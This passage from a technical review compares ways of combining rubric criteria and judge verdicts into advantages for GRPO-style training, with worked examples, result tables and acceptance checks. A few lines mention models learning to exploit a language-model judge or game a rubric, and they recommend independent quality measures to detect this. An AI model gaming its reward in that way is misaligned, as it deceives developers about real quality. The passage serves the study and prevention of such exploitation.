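Errors shared by the whole group did little harm, while errors specific to a response usually did more. Many conditions were run only once or twice, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Flipping all the results in a group turns every reward $r$ into $1-r$, which exactly reverses the advantages. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage is still 80% of the clean one, which explains why shared errors did little harm. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average of two evaluations late in training was within one percentage point of the clean run, although the confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

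The analogy suggests that, under per-criterion normalization, judge errors are dangerous when they differ across the responses in a group. If a judge misreads a criterion and wrongly fails all eight responses, the criterion is constant and has no effect. If the judge wrongly fails only one, the criterion gets full weight. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted their results. The trained model finished at 0.869 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 0.652 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also passed more wrong ones. The judges scored different responses, so we can't tell from this comparison which property caused the gap.

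Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, had the same judge score the same groups of responses twice against a rubric and compared the two resulting updates. Because all responses in a group share one mean and one standard deviation, a change in a single score shifted the advantages of the whole group, and sometimes the two updates pointed in opposing directions. Their method uses such pairs to estimate how far the advantages could plausibly move, and drops groups whose update might then reverse. In a test on a 4-billion-parameter model, it kept about 70% of groups, and 4.7% of the kept updates conflicted with the second scoring. Dropping the same number of groups at random left 15.4% in conflict, roughly the rate to expect without any screening. The average score over ten benchmarks was 60.3 with the method and 55.4 with ordinary GRPO.

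These rewards were totals over a rubric. Under per-criterion normalization, one changed verdict shifts the group's scores on that criterion only, but the other criteria don't dilute the shift. Rescoring with the same judge also misses any error the judge repeats, so the 15.4% measures only the judge's inconsistency.

### Why fractional scores are riskier than pass/fail scores

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of amplification. It studies recommendation using Reddit threads where people ask for films or books and several others reply with different titles. The starting point is a method that scores a model's list against one randomly chosen reply. The choice of reply accounts for 85% of the variance of the advantages, and in 55% of comparisons every list gets the same score.

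Li and colleagues prove that averaging the reward over all replies can backfire under GRPO. With pass/fail rewards in groups of eight, the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation varies by a factor of at most about 1.5, as noted earlier, but averaged rewards have no such limit. For example, if one of 40 people named a title and only one list in the group contains it, that list gets a reward of 0.025 and the others get 0. After normalization, its advantage is the same as if all 40 people had named the title.

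The experiments show that this is a worst case. One run with averaged rewards and division by the group's standard deviation diverged on a 3-billion-parameter model after about 850 steps. With a control on list length, the same set-up trained normally on a 2-billion-parameter model, where dividing by the group's standard deviation helped. Across ten combinations of model and dataset with the original reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave higher test recall than dividing by the batch's in six and lower recall in four. The preferred method avoids the problem by rewarding any title that someone named, which keeps the scores at 0 or 1. It reached the original method's recall in 25% to 53% of the training steps.

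A pass/fail criterion therefore has a built-in limit on amplification in small groups, while a criterion graded from 0 to 10 does not. Averaging several verdicts into a fraction removes this limit.

### Criteria judged by a language model

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* includes a baseline that standardizes each criterion separately and then averages the results, using a language-model judge on science questions. The closest competitor that sums criteria first is RuscaRL, which also gives the model hints from the rubric while it writes some of its training responses. After 100 updates of Qwen3-4B, the per-criterion baseline scored 0.1 to 3.3 points higher than RuscaRL on all four benchmarks. RuscaRL's hints confound the comparison, and differences this small could be due to chance, but judge noise did not make per-criterion normalization fail outright on a real rubric. The baseline also excluded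 some criteria by rules that the next part examines.

### Safeguards and their cost

Each safeguard below also weakens the training signal from real failures or has some other drawback. The table shows how each one affects a single false fail in a group of eight, for a pass/fail criterion with a true pass rate of 98% and a judge that errs 2% of the time. Without a safeguard, the wrongly failed response gets a normalized advantage of −2.47 on the criterion.

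| Safeguard | Setting | Effect on the false fail | Effect on a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor under the divisor | 0.5 | −1.75 | The same reduction |
| Clipping | ±1.5 | −1.50 | The same reduction |
| Weight by reliability | × 0.48 | −1.19 | Counts about half |
| Minimum reliability | 0.8 | 0 | Ignored |
| Majority of three verdicts | – | Occurs about 17 times less often | Kept if the judge usually spots it |
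| Scale pooled over prompts | Batch standard deviation | −4.5 | Counts more as well |

A floor sets a minimum for the standard deviation used in normalization. For pass/fail criteria in groups of eight, a floor under 0.354 has no effect, because a single dissenting verdict already produces that much spread. A floor of 0.5 affects groups with one or two dissenting verdicts, and a floor of 1 leaves every pass/fail criterion centred but not rescaled. In the tile example, a floor of 0.5 still puts response 4 last, so a real omission would still be discouraged most.

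Graded criteria need their own floors. On a scale from 0 to 10, a floor of 0.5 points does little, while a floor of half the range would halve the weight of quality in the tile group. A sensible floor is how much the judge's scores vary when it grades the same response again. If that is one point, a lone 9 among seven 8s gets +0.88 instead of +2.47, and groups in which quality really varies are unaffected.

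**Clipping.** *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* clips standardized scores to the range from −5 to 5. This has no effect in a group of eight, where the largest possible score is 2.65 with the paper's standard-deviation divisor of $G$, and 2.47 with $G-1$. A clip at 5 first takes effect in groups of 27. A clip low enough to limit a lone verdict in a group of eight (below 2.47 with divisor $G-1$) would also shorten the tail of graded criteria, where an extreme score may be deserved. Clipping at 5 makes more sense after GDPO's batch step, which gave a single failed verdict a score of −13.2 in an earlier example.

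A developer can divide each criterion's scores by a standard deviation pooled over many prompts, so that a group with little spread doesn't set its own scale. This works well for graded criteria. If quality typically has a standard deviation of 2.45, a stray point in a group of equally good answers counts as 0.36 instead of 2.47. For pass/fail criteria that nearly every response meets, pooling amplifies the noise further. Most groups have no spread at all, which pulls the pooled standard deviation down to 0.19, compared with 0.35 in a group with one false fail. The false fail then grows from −2.47 to −4.5, so these criteria also need a floor on the standard deviation. Fixing the scales before training has the same weakness, though Ichihara and colleagues found that it worked almost as well as MO-GRPO for translation, where both scores were continuous.

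**Repeated judging** is the only safeguard here that separates errors from real failures, because it adds information. If the judge's errors are independent between attempts, a majority of three verdicts fails a correct response 0.12% of the time instead of 2%. Verdicts on a criterion that every response meets then vary in about 1% of groups of eight instead of 15%, and at a true pass rate of 98%, real differences account for 94% of the variance instead of 48%. Repeated judging takes three times as many judge calls, and it can catch fewer subtle failures. If the judge spots a certain kind of omission only 30% of the time, a majority vote catches it 22% of the time.

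Averaging the three verdicts is a mistake unless the developer also sets a floor on the standard deviation. If one of the 24 verdicts in a group is wrong, one response scores 0.67 and the others score 1.00. The 0.67 standardizes to −2.47 again, and this now happens in 38% of groups instead of 15%. With a floor of 0.5, the same response gets only −0.58.

To save judge calls, a developer can recheck only the fails on criteria that nearly every response passes. With 2% false fails, this means rechecking about one fail in every six groups of eight responses. Accepting a fail only if at least one of two further verdicts confirms it reduces the false-fail rate to 0.08%. Rechecking only fails won't catch omissions that the judge overlooked the first time. Repeated judging also can't correct an error that the judge makes every time, though a different judge might.

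MO-GRPO's equal coefficients ignore differences in reliability between judges, and Ichihara and colleagues leave confidence-based weights to future work. One option is to multiply each stated weight by the share of the judge's score variance that comes from true differences between responses. A developer can estimate this share without knowing the true scores by having the judge score a sample of responses twice. If the errors are independent, the share equals the correlation between the two sets of scores.

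A stricter option is to drop unreliable criteria. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* requires a reliability of at least 0.8, and whether a criterion qualifies depends on how reliability is measured. At a pass rate of 98% with 2% errors, two scorings agree on 96% of responses, but the correlation between them is only 0.48. Raw agreement is a poor test because a judge that passes everything would agree with itself 100% of the time. But a correlation of 0.8 would require an error rate of about 0.5% on this criterion. Applied strictly, that threshold would remove safety criteria meant to catch rare, serious failures. Majority voting avoids this by raising their reliability above the threshold.

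### The eligibility rules in practice

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* sets three conditions for a criterion, on spread, valid scores and reliability. A criterion that misses any of them contributes nothing, and its weight is not redistributed to other criteria in its category. These rules are a useful starting point, but they would not have prevented the false fail on response 4.

The spread condition's threshold of 5% of the range filters out small differences on graded criteria. On a scale from 0 to 10, if one response differs from the rest by one point, the standard deviation is 3.3% of the range and the criterion drops out. If it differs by two points, the standard deviation is 6.6% and the criterion stays. Ignoring a lone one-point difference loses little. On a pass/fail criterion, a single differing verdict still exceeds the threshold, whether or not it is correct.

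Requiring at least six valid scores out of eight avoids computing statistics from too few responses. However, if the judge's replies for three responses are unreadable, a real failure in another response goes unpunished. The reliability condition had no effect in the reported science runs because the developers set every criterion's reliability to 1 instead of measuring it.

Keeping the weights fixed reduces the influence of a lone criterion when other criteria vary. If only one of five equally weighted criteria in a category is active, it has a fifth of the category's weight, while the baseline that averages over active criteria would give it more. But the method rescales the advantages again at the end, which restores a false fail to full size when it is the only difference in a group. The effect of the eligibility rules on the results is unknown because the experiments don't test them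 separately.

A developer who adopts these rules would need to measure reliability and add a floor for pass/fail criteria. If a rare failure is serious enough to deserve its full weight, the developer can recheck the verdict with a few more judge calls and keep that weight. A floor, a clip or an exclusion would reduce or remove it.

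## Choosing an aggregation scheme and checking it

Per-criterion normalization amplifies noise because it recomputes each criterion's scale from a single small group of responses. Developers can improve the balance between criteria in other ways, and the right one depends on what is wrong with the current balance.

### Fixed scales

The simplest alternative is to measure each criterion's spread once, on a calibration set, and divide its scores by that number for the whole run. Ichihara and colleagues tested this as Pre-Norm. They estimated the mean and variance of each reward on the 2021 translation texts, computed advantages from those fixed values and tested the model on the 2024 texts. Neither Pre-Norm nor MO-GRPO led to reward hacking, and MO-GRPO did slightly better. They conclude that the key is to scale each reward reasonably rather than to normalize within every group.

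Suppose the author of the tile rubric decides that one pass is worth five points of quality, and the developer divides every quality grade by 5. Response 3 then has the highest total (3.0) and response 4 the lowest (1.8). The order is the same as under per-criterion normalization, apart from two ties. In a group of uniformly good answers, however, per-criterion normalization would strongly discourage a lone 7.9 among seven 8s, while the fixed scale lowers its total by only 0.02. This protection is lost if no other criterion varies and the developer then divides the total by the group's standard deviation. Fixed scales therefore work best with centring alone or with a batch-wide divisor.

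Ichihara and colleagues note that Pre-Norm needs an extra pass over the data before training, and that learning becomes unstable because reward statistics differ between kinds of text. In their Chinese data, a scale that suits one kind of text can be wrong by a factor of two for another. Pre-Norm also subtracts a fixed mean, which may add to the instability because every translation of an easy text can get a positive advantage and every translation of a hard one a negative advantage. These offsets cancel on average but add noise to each update. A developer can avoid this noise by subtracting the group's own mean and fixing only the divisor.

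Calibration is harder when every prompt has its own rubric, because no criterion is shared across prompts. The developer would have to sample and judge several responses to every prompt before training, and would learn little from them. For a criterion with a 95% pass rate, eight verdicts usually all agree, so their standard deviation is zero and can't be used as a divisor.

A workable substitute is to use one scale per type of score. Pass/fail criteria already share a unit, and their stated weights set how much a pass is worth. Graded criteria on the same 0-to-10 scale can share one divisor. If every criterion in a rubric is pass/fail, this rescaling changes nothing, and any remaining imbalance comes from pass rates.

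### Gating one criterion on another

Liu and colleagues write gating as a change to the raw score. Criterion $k$ pays out only if criterion $l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde s_{k,i} = \begin{cases} s_{k,i} & \text{if } s_{l,i} \ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They recommend it because stated weights had little effect in their mathematics task. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they kept the weight of correctness at 1 and lowered the weight of the length reward. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently increase that share. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

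Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. A more specific explanation is that some groups contain no correct answer, so only length varies in them. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, this happens in 44% of its groups of 16. Under standard GRPO, the length weight cancels out in these groups, as noted earlier. GDPO keeps the weight within the group, but its batch step can undo part of the reduction.

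Gating removes the signal from those groups, because a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. The table compares the plain and gated length rewards, both with a weight of 1.

| | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, gated | Overlong, plain | Overlong, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GRPO | 50.2% | 53.3% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| AIME, GDPO | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| Average of five test sets, GRPO | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.9% | 10.7% |
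| Average of five test sets, GDPO | 68.9% | 70.3% | 0.2% | 4.9% |

On AIME, GDPO with gating is the only one of the four runs to beat the untrained model's 55.4% accuracy. Gating raises GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, or about one and a half of the 30 problems. It also makes the model follow the length limit less closely, although the untrained model exceeded that limit on 85.6% of its AIME answers. The GRPO model also follows the limit less closely with gating, but its average accuracy does not change.

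Gating also made the effect of the weights more predictable. Lowering the weight of the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the overlong share under both methods. Developers should therefore set the gates before tuning the weights.

Gating can also stop a model from learning the gated criterion. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares adding rewards with multiplying them, which gates each reward on the other, on science questions. On the hard GPQA questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B formatted 37.3% of its answers correctly before training, 77.5% after training on the sum and 38.0% after training on the product. It answered only about 28% correctly in both cases, so correct formatting rarely earned a reward under the product. On the easier ScienceQA, where the untrained model was already right 73% of the time, the product raised correct formatting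 to 98.3%. However, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B did better on GPQA with the product than with the sum.

Gating is safest when a minor criterion counts only if the response meets an essential one, and the model already meets the essential one fairly often. If 20% of responses meet the essential criterion, 83% of groups of eight contain at least one that does, compared with only 34% of groups if the pass rate is 5%. PAPO also normalizes the gated criterion only among responses that pass the gate.

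### When criteria disagree

A response can be above average on one criterion and below average on another, so its standardized scores partly cancel. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, a different team from GDPO's, drop such responses from the update. Their strict rule removes a response if any two of its standardized scores have opposite signs. A softer rule keeps it if

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k z_{k,i}\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k z_{k,i}\right|} > \tau.$$

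The ratio is 1 when all the criteria agree and 0 when they cancel completely. The threshold $\tau$ is 0.8 in most of the reported experiments. Both versions then multiply the prompt's update by the share of responses that remain, so a prompt with mostly conflicting responses counts less.

The main test is tool calling. The figures are accuracy on API-Bank, a benchmark of 597 questions, averaged over five training runs and shown with the standard deviation between runs.

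| Model and rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, strict | GD²PO, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two | 51.5 ± 3.2 | 50.9 ± 6.4 | 53.0 ± 4.0 | 52.4 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, two | 61.2 ± 1.0 | 61.6 ± 2.0 | 62.9 ± 1.6 | 62.4 ± 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 55.4 ± 2.0 | 58.8 ± 5.0 | 58.8 ± 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three | 47.8 ± 8.0 | 55.3 ± 2.6 | 54.5 ± 3.1 | 56.0 ± 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, three | 60.4 ± 3.1 | 60.5 ± 3.1 | 60.8 ± 2.6 | 61.0 ± 1.4 |
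| Llama-3.1-8B, three | 56.9 ± 2.0 | 60.7 ± 2.0 | 61.4 ± 1.4 | 62.8 ± 3.0 |

The ratio rule beats GDPO in all six rows, but never by more than about 1.4 standard errors. The consistent leads suggest a small real gain, although all six come from one benchmark. The table also provides a replicated comparison of GRPO and GDPO. With rewards for correctness and length, GDPO is behind GRPO on two of three models. With an added format reward, GDPO leads on all three, and its 3.8-point lead on Llama is about three standard errors.

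In the tile group, all eight responses have standardized scores of both signs, so the strict rule removes all of them. The ratio rule keeps only response 3 at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.8. Response 4, which lacks the bleach warning, has a ratio of 0.41, so it is filtered out and receives no penalty.

The strict rule discards more responses as the rubric gets longer. Suppose a response is equally likely to be above or below average on each criterion, independently of the others. With four varying criteria, the rule keeps 12.5% of responses, and with ten it keeps 0.2%.

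Xu and colleagues found that filtering also discards good answers. In their tool-calling data, 23% of the responses the strict rule removed exactly matched the reference tool call when there were two rewards, and 27% did when there were three. Their method, GPDPO, recovers some of the lost information by comparing responses in pairs. One response Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Between 87% and 88% of the removed responses dominated another response in their group or were dominated by one.

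GPDPO keeps the strict filter for the ordinary update and adds a loss for every dominance pair that includes a removed response:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_w) - u(y_l)]\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ the worse one, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The term $u(y)$ is the average change in the log-probability of the response's tokens since the model sampled it. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Responses that passed the filter are only fixed points of comparison.

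In the tile group, dominance gives nine pairs. Six rank the four responses with clear layouts by quality, and three rank responses 2, 6 and 8 by quality. The model would therefore learn to improve quality without giving up layout or the warning, which it would not learn from this group under standard GRPO or GDPO. But response 4 belongs to no pair, because its quality grade is the highest, so nothing discourages the model from omitting the warning as that response does.

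GPDPO had the highest API-Bank accuracy in all four combinations of model size and reward set, leading GDPO by 0.5 to 4.0 points and GD²PO by 0.8 to 2.5. Each accuracy comes from one evaluation of one selected run, while accuracy in the five-run GD²PO experiments varied between runs by 1 to 8 points. Dominance becomes rarer as criteria are added. If each response has an independent 50% chance of passing each criterion, one response dominates the other in 59% of pairs with three criteria and 11% with ten.

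Two other methods avoid putting conflicting criteria into one advantage. One is Liang and colleagues' PRISM, which trains one version of the model for each reward, plus one that captures failures on any of them. The versions share almost all parameters, and PRISM combines their next-token scores at sampling time, so a developer can change the weights without retraining. Computation grows with the number of rewards plus one, which rules out a rubric with 18 criteria. PRISM had the best overall score on all three models, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B the reported GPQA average is 58.5, while its components average 47.6. Using 47.6 reduces PRISM's lead over GDPO from 8.0 points to 2.6.

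The other method applies each criterion to the part of the response that it concerns. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a judge links each criterion to a reasoning step, and only that step's tokens receive the normalized score. The reward for the final answer is normalized separately and applies to all tokens. Among 1,000 sampled mathematics solutions, 18.2% of the steps in correct solutions were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in incorrect ones were right, so a single advantage per response often reinforces wrong steps or penalizes right ones.

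Average accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter model was 3.57 points higher than with a single rubric score per response. The share of responses that kept rechecking themselves without finishing fell from 48.1% to 26.5% on AIME 2025. Xie and colleagues' claim that a response can't raise its advantage by gaming the rubric is too strong, because the rubric score still adds to the advantage of the step's tokens. The method also compares step 3 of one response with step 3 of another, even if the two steps do different work, and a criterion such as clear layout doesn't belong to any one step.

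### Weights from difficulty and discrimination

Educational testing has a long-established way to combine pass/fail items of unequal difficulty, called item response theory. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to rubrics. They assume that each response has a single underlying quality $z$ and that criterion $j$ is passed with probability

$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big),$$

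where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which half of the responses pass, and the discrimination $a_j$ determines how sharply the pass rate rises around that point. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and it keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward for a response is the value of $z$ that best explains its verdicts, given a prior that keeps $z$ near zero. Standard GRPO then normalizes these rewards.

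The model also gives an answer to how much a nearly saturated criterion should count. Yazdani and colleagues prove that, around a given quality level, a weighted sum carries the most information about quality when each weight is proportional to

$$\frac{a_j\,\phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)}{P_j(1-P_j)},$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. The table compares this weight, for criteria with equal discrimination, with the factor $1/\sqrt{P_j(1-P_j)}$ that per-criterion normalization applies in large groups. Both columns are relative to a pass rate of 50%.

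| Pass rate | Item response theory | Per-criterion normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 2.29 |
| 99% | 1.69 | 5.03 |

The theory therefore supports some extra weight for criteria with extreme pass rates, but much less than per-criterion normalization gives them in large groups. This result assumes a normal curve. With a logistic curve, which is equally common in testing, the best weight is the criterion's discrimination, whatever its pass rate.

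Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four rubric datasets, with eight responses per prompt and GPT-5.5 as the judge. The scores are the weighted share of available rubric points, averaged over the datasets.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum, standard GRPO | 73.8 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| Item response theory, network fixed before training | 75.2 |
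| Item response theory, network updated during training | 75.5 |

POW3R, by Tyagi and colleagues, and DIVA, by Cook and colleagues, also adapt the weights to the current responses. According to Yazdani and colleagues, POW3R rescales human weights by how well each criterion distinguishes the responses, and DIVA weights criteria by the variance of their scores. Both appear to favour criteria whose scores already vary, which is the opposite of GDPO's correction. If DIVA's weights are proportional to variance, a criterion that four of eight responses pass has 3.5 times the effective weight of one that seven pass, compared with 1.5 times under a plain sum.

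The differences in the table are small, and each row is a single training run. On two other models, the share of criteria met with the item-response reward was 0.2 points lower and 0.1 points higher than with standard GRPO. The gains on Qwen3.5-4B were larger on difficult criteria, at 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty bands. None of the runs used per-criterion normalization, so the table doesn't show which of the two approaches works better.

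The clearest practical benefit is less judging, because the difficulty and discrimination estimates also predict which criteria will be most informative for the current group, and the judge can skip the rest. With half the criteria, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of standard GRPO with full judging, and each training step on the medical and science data took 23.5% to 28.7% less time. Choosing half the criteria at random lowered standard GRPO's score by 2.3 points.

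The method assumes a single underlying quality, which makes it unsuitable for some rubrics. In the tile group, the responses with clear layouts have lower grades for quality, so the verdicts don't all fit one scale. The reward also doesn't use the stated weights. A ten-point safety criterion and a one-point style criterion count equally if they have the same difficulty and discrimination, so the developer would have to enforce safety through a gate.

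### From diagnosis to scheme

A plain weighted sum is a reasonable default for pass/fail criteria with a reliable judge. The following checks show when to depart from it, starting with the judge because an unreliable judge distorts every later measurement.

1. **Unreliable judge.** Have the judge score a few hundred responses twice and correlate the two sets of scores for each criterion. If the correlation is low, repair the criterion or its judge before normalizing it separately.
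2. **Must-have criterion.** List the failures that no amount of quality should offset. If most groups contain a response that avoids the failure, gate the other criteria on it. If few do, start with partial credit or hints, because a gate would leave those groups without a signal.
3. **Mismatched ranges.** Decide how many points on each graded criterion are worth one pass, and divide by that number. If a learned reward model has no interpretable units, calibrate its scale on a sample. Normalize within the group if the scale changes from prompt to prompt.
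4. **Saturated criteria.** Leave a criterion alone if nearly every response really meets it, and make the behaviour easier to reach if nearly every response fails.
5. **Conflicting criteria.** Look for a criterion whose correlation with the advantage stays negative over many groups. If its author would not accept that trade, raise its weight until the correlation is positive. With two or three rewards, Pareto pairs or conflict filtering are worth testing. With a long rubric, linking criteria to parts of the response is more promising, because few responses pass the strict filter.

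The order of the calculation matters as much as the choice of scheme. Gates come first, then rescaling, stated weights, the sum, and finally centring within the group and any division.

In the tile example, a developer who has confirmed that response 4 lacks the warning would set its quality and layout scores to zero and divide the other quality grades by 5. Standard GRPO then gives response 4 an advantage of −2.39 and response 3 the highest, +0.80. Quality and layout still conflict among the other seven responses, and a single group can't resolve that conflict.

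### Acceptance checks

**Held-out pass rates.** The developer should compare each criterion's pass rate before and after training, on prompts not used in training, because the average can rise while a safety criterion falls. With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for a criterion with a 95% pass rate and 0.3 points for one at 99.5%, so detecting a small drop in the pass rate of a criterion that rarely fails takes more prompts. For prompt-specific rubrics, the developer can group criteria by category or by their pass rate before training, as Yazdani and colleagues do with their difficulty bands.

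At least one quality measure, such as human preferences or a separate benchmark, should play no part in the reward. Otherwise, a model that has learned to exploit the judge looks as if it has improved. The GPT-4o-mini comparisons in the MO-GRPO experiments served this purpose.

The fairest baseline for per-criterion normalization is a weighted sum that starts with the same balance among criteria. The developer measures each criterion's average within-group standard deviation before training, divides the criterion's stated weight by it, and keeps the resulting weights fixed. If this baseline does as well as per-criterion normalization, the gain came from correcting the criteria's scales, and renormalizing in every group is unnecessary.

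Comparing two aggregation schemes requires several training runs of each. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the schemes' mean accuracies over five runs each has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a lead of less than about 2.5 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting a one-point gain with the same confidence would take 32 runs per scheme. A developer who can't run that many should treat schemes that close as tied and choose the simpler one.

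A developer can test an aggregation scheme by adding a criterion with random verdicts and logging how much it moves the advantages. Its pass rate should match that of a real criterion the model has nearly mastered, such as 98%. If the noise criterion fails response 3 in the tile group, that response's advantage drops from +0.07 to −0.41 under standard GRPO. Under per-criterion normalization, it drops from +1.09 to −1.38, which turns the best response into one of the worst. The developer can calculate this from saved scores without training on the noise, then set floors or clips according to how much disturbance is acceptable.

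| Comparison | Outside quality measure | Rescaled-sum baseline | Repeated training runs | Noise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues, MO-GRPO | Translation only | Pre-Norm comes close | Stated only for the simulation | No |
| Liu and colleagues, GDPO | Benchmark accuracy | No | Stated only for tool calling | No |
| *GD2PO* | Tool calling only | No | Five, for tool calling | No |
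| Xu and colleagues, GPDPO | Benchmark accuracy | No | No | No |
| Yazdani and colleagues, item response theory | Two other rubric benchmarks | Not needed, all criteria are pass/fail | No | Simulated judge errors |

The GD²PO experiments on helpfulness and safety score the trained models with the same reward models used in training, so they can't show whether the models exploited those rewards. Yazdani and colleagues add two rubric benchmarks, HealthBench and ResearchQA, but these are only partly independent because they also score responses by the criteria they meet. The item-response reward scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than standard GRPO on these benchmarks.

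The missing rescaled sum matters most for GDPO and GPDPO because their tool-calling rewards have very different ranges. PAPO and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* use random rewards as controls, but not to compare standard GRPO with per-criterion normalization.

Yazdani and colleagues come closest to a noise test by corrupting verdicts and measuring how far the advantages move from the clean ones. Their reward was more robust than a plain count of criteria met when errors affected particular criteria. The plain count did better when errors affected all criteria equally or when the judge was more lenient toward responses of a certain length.
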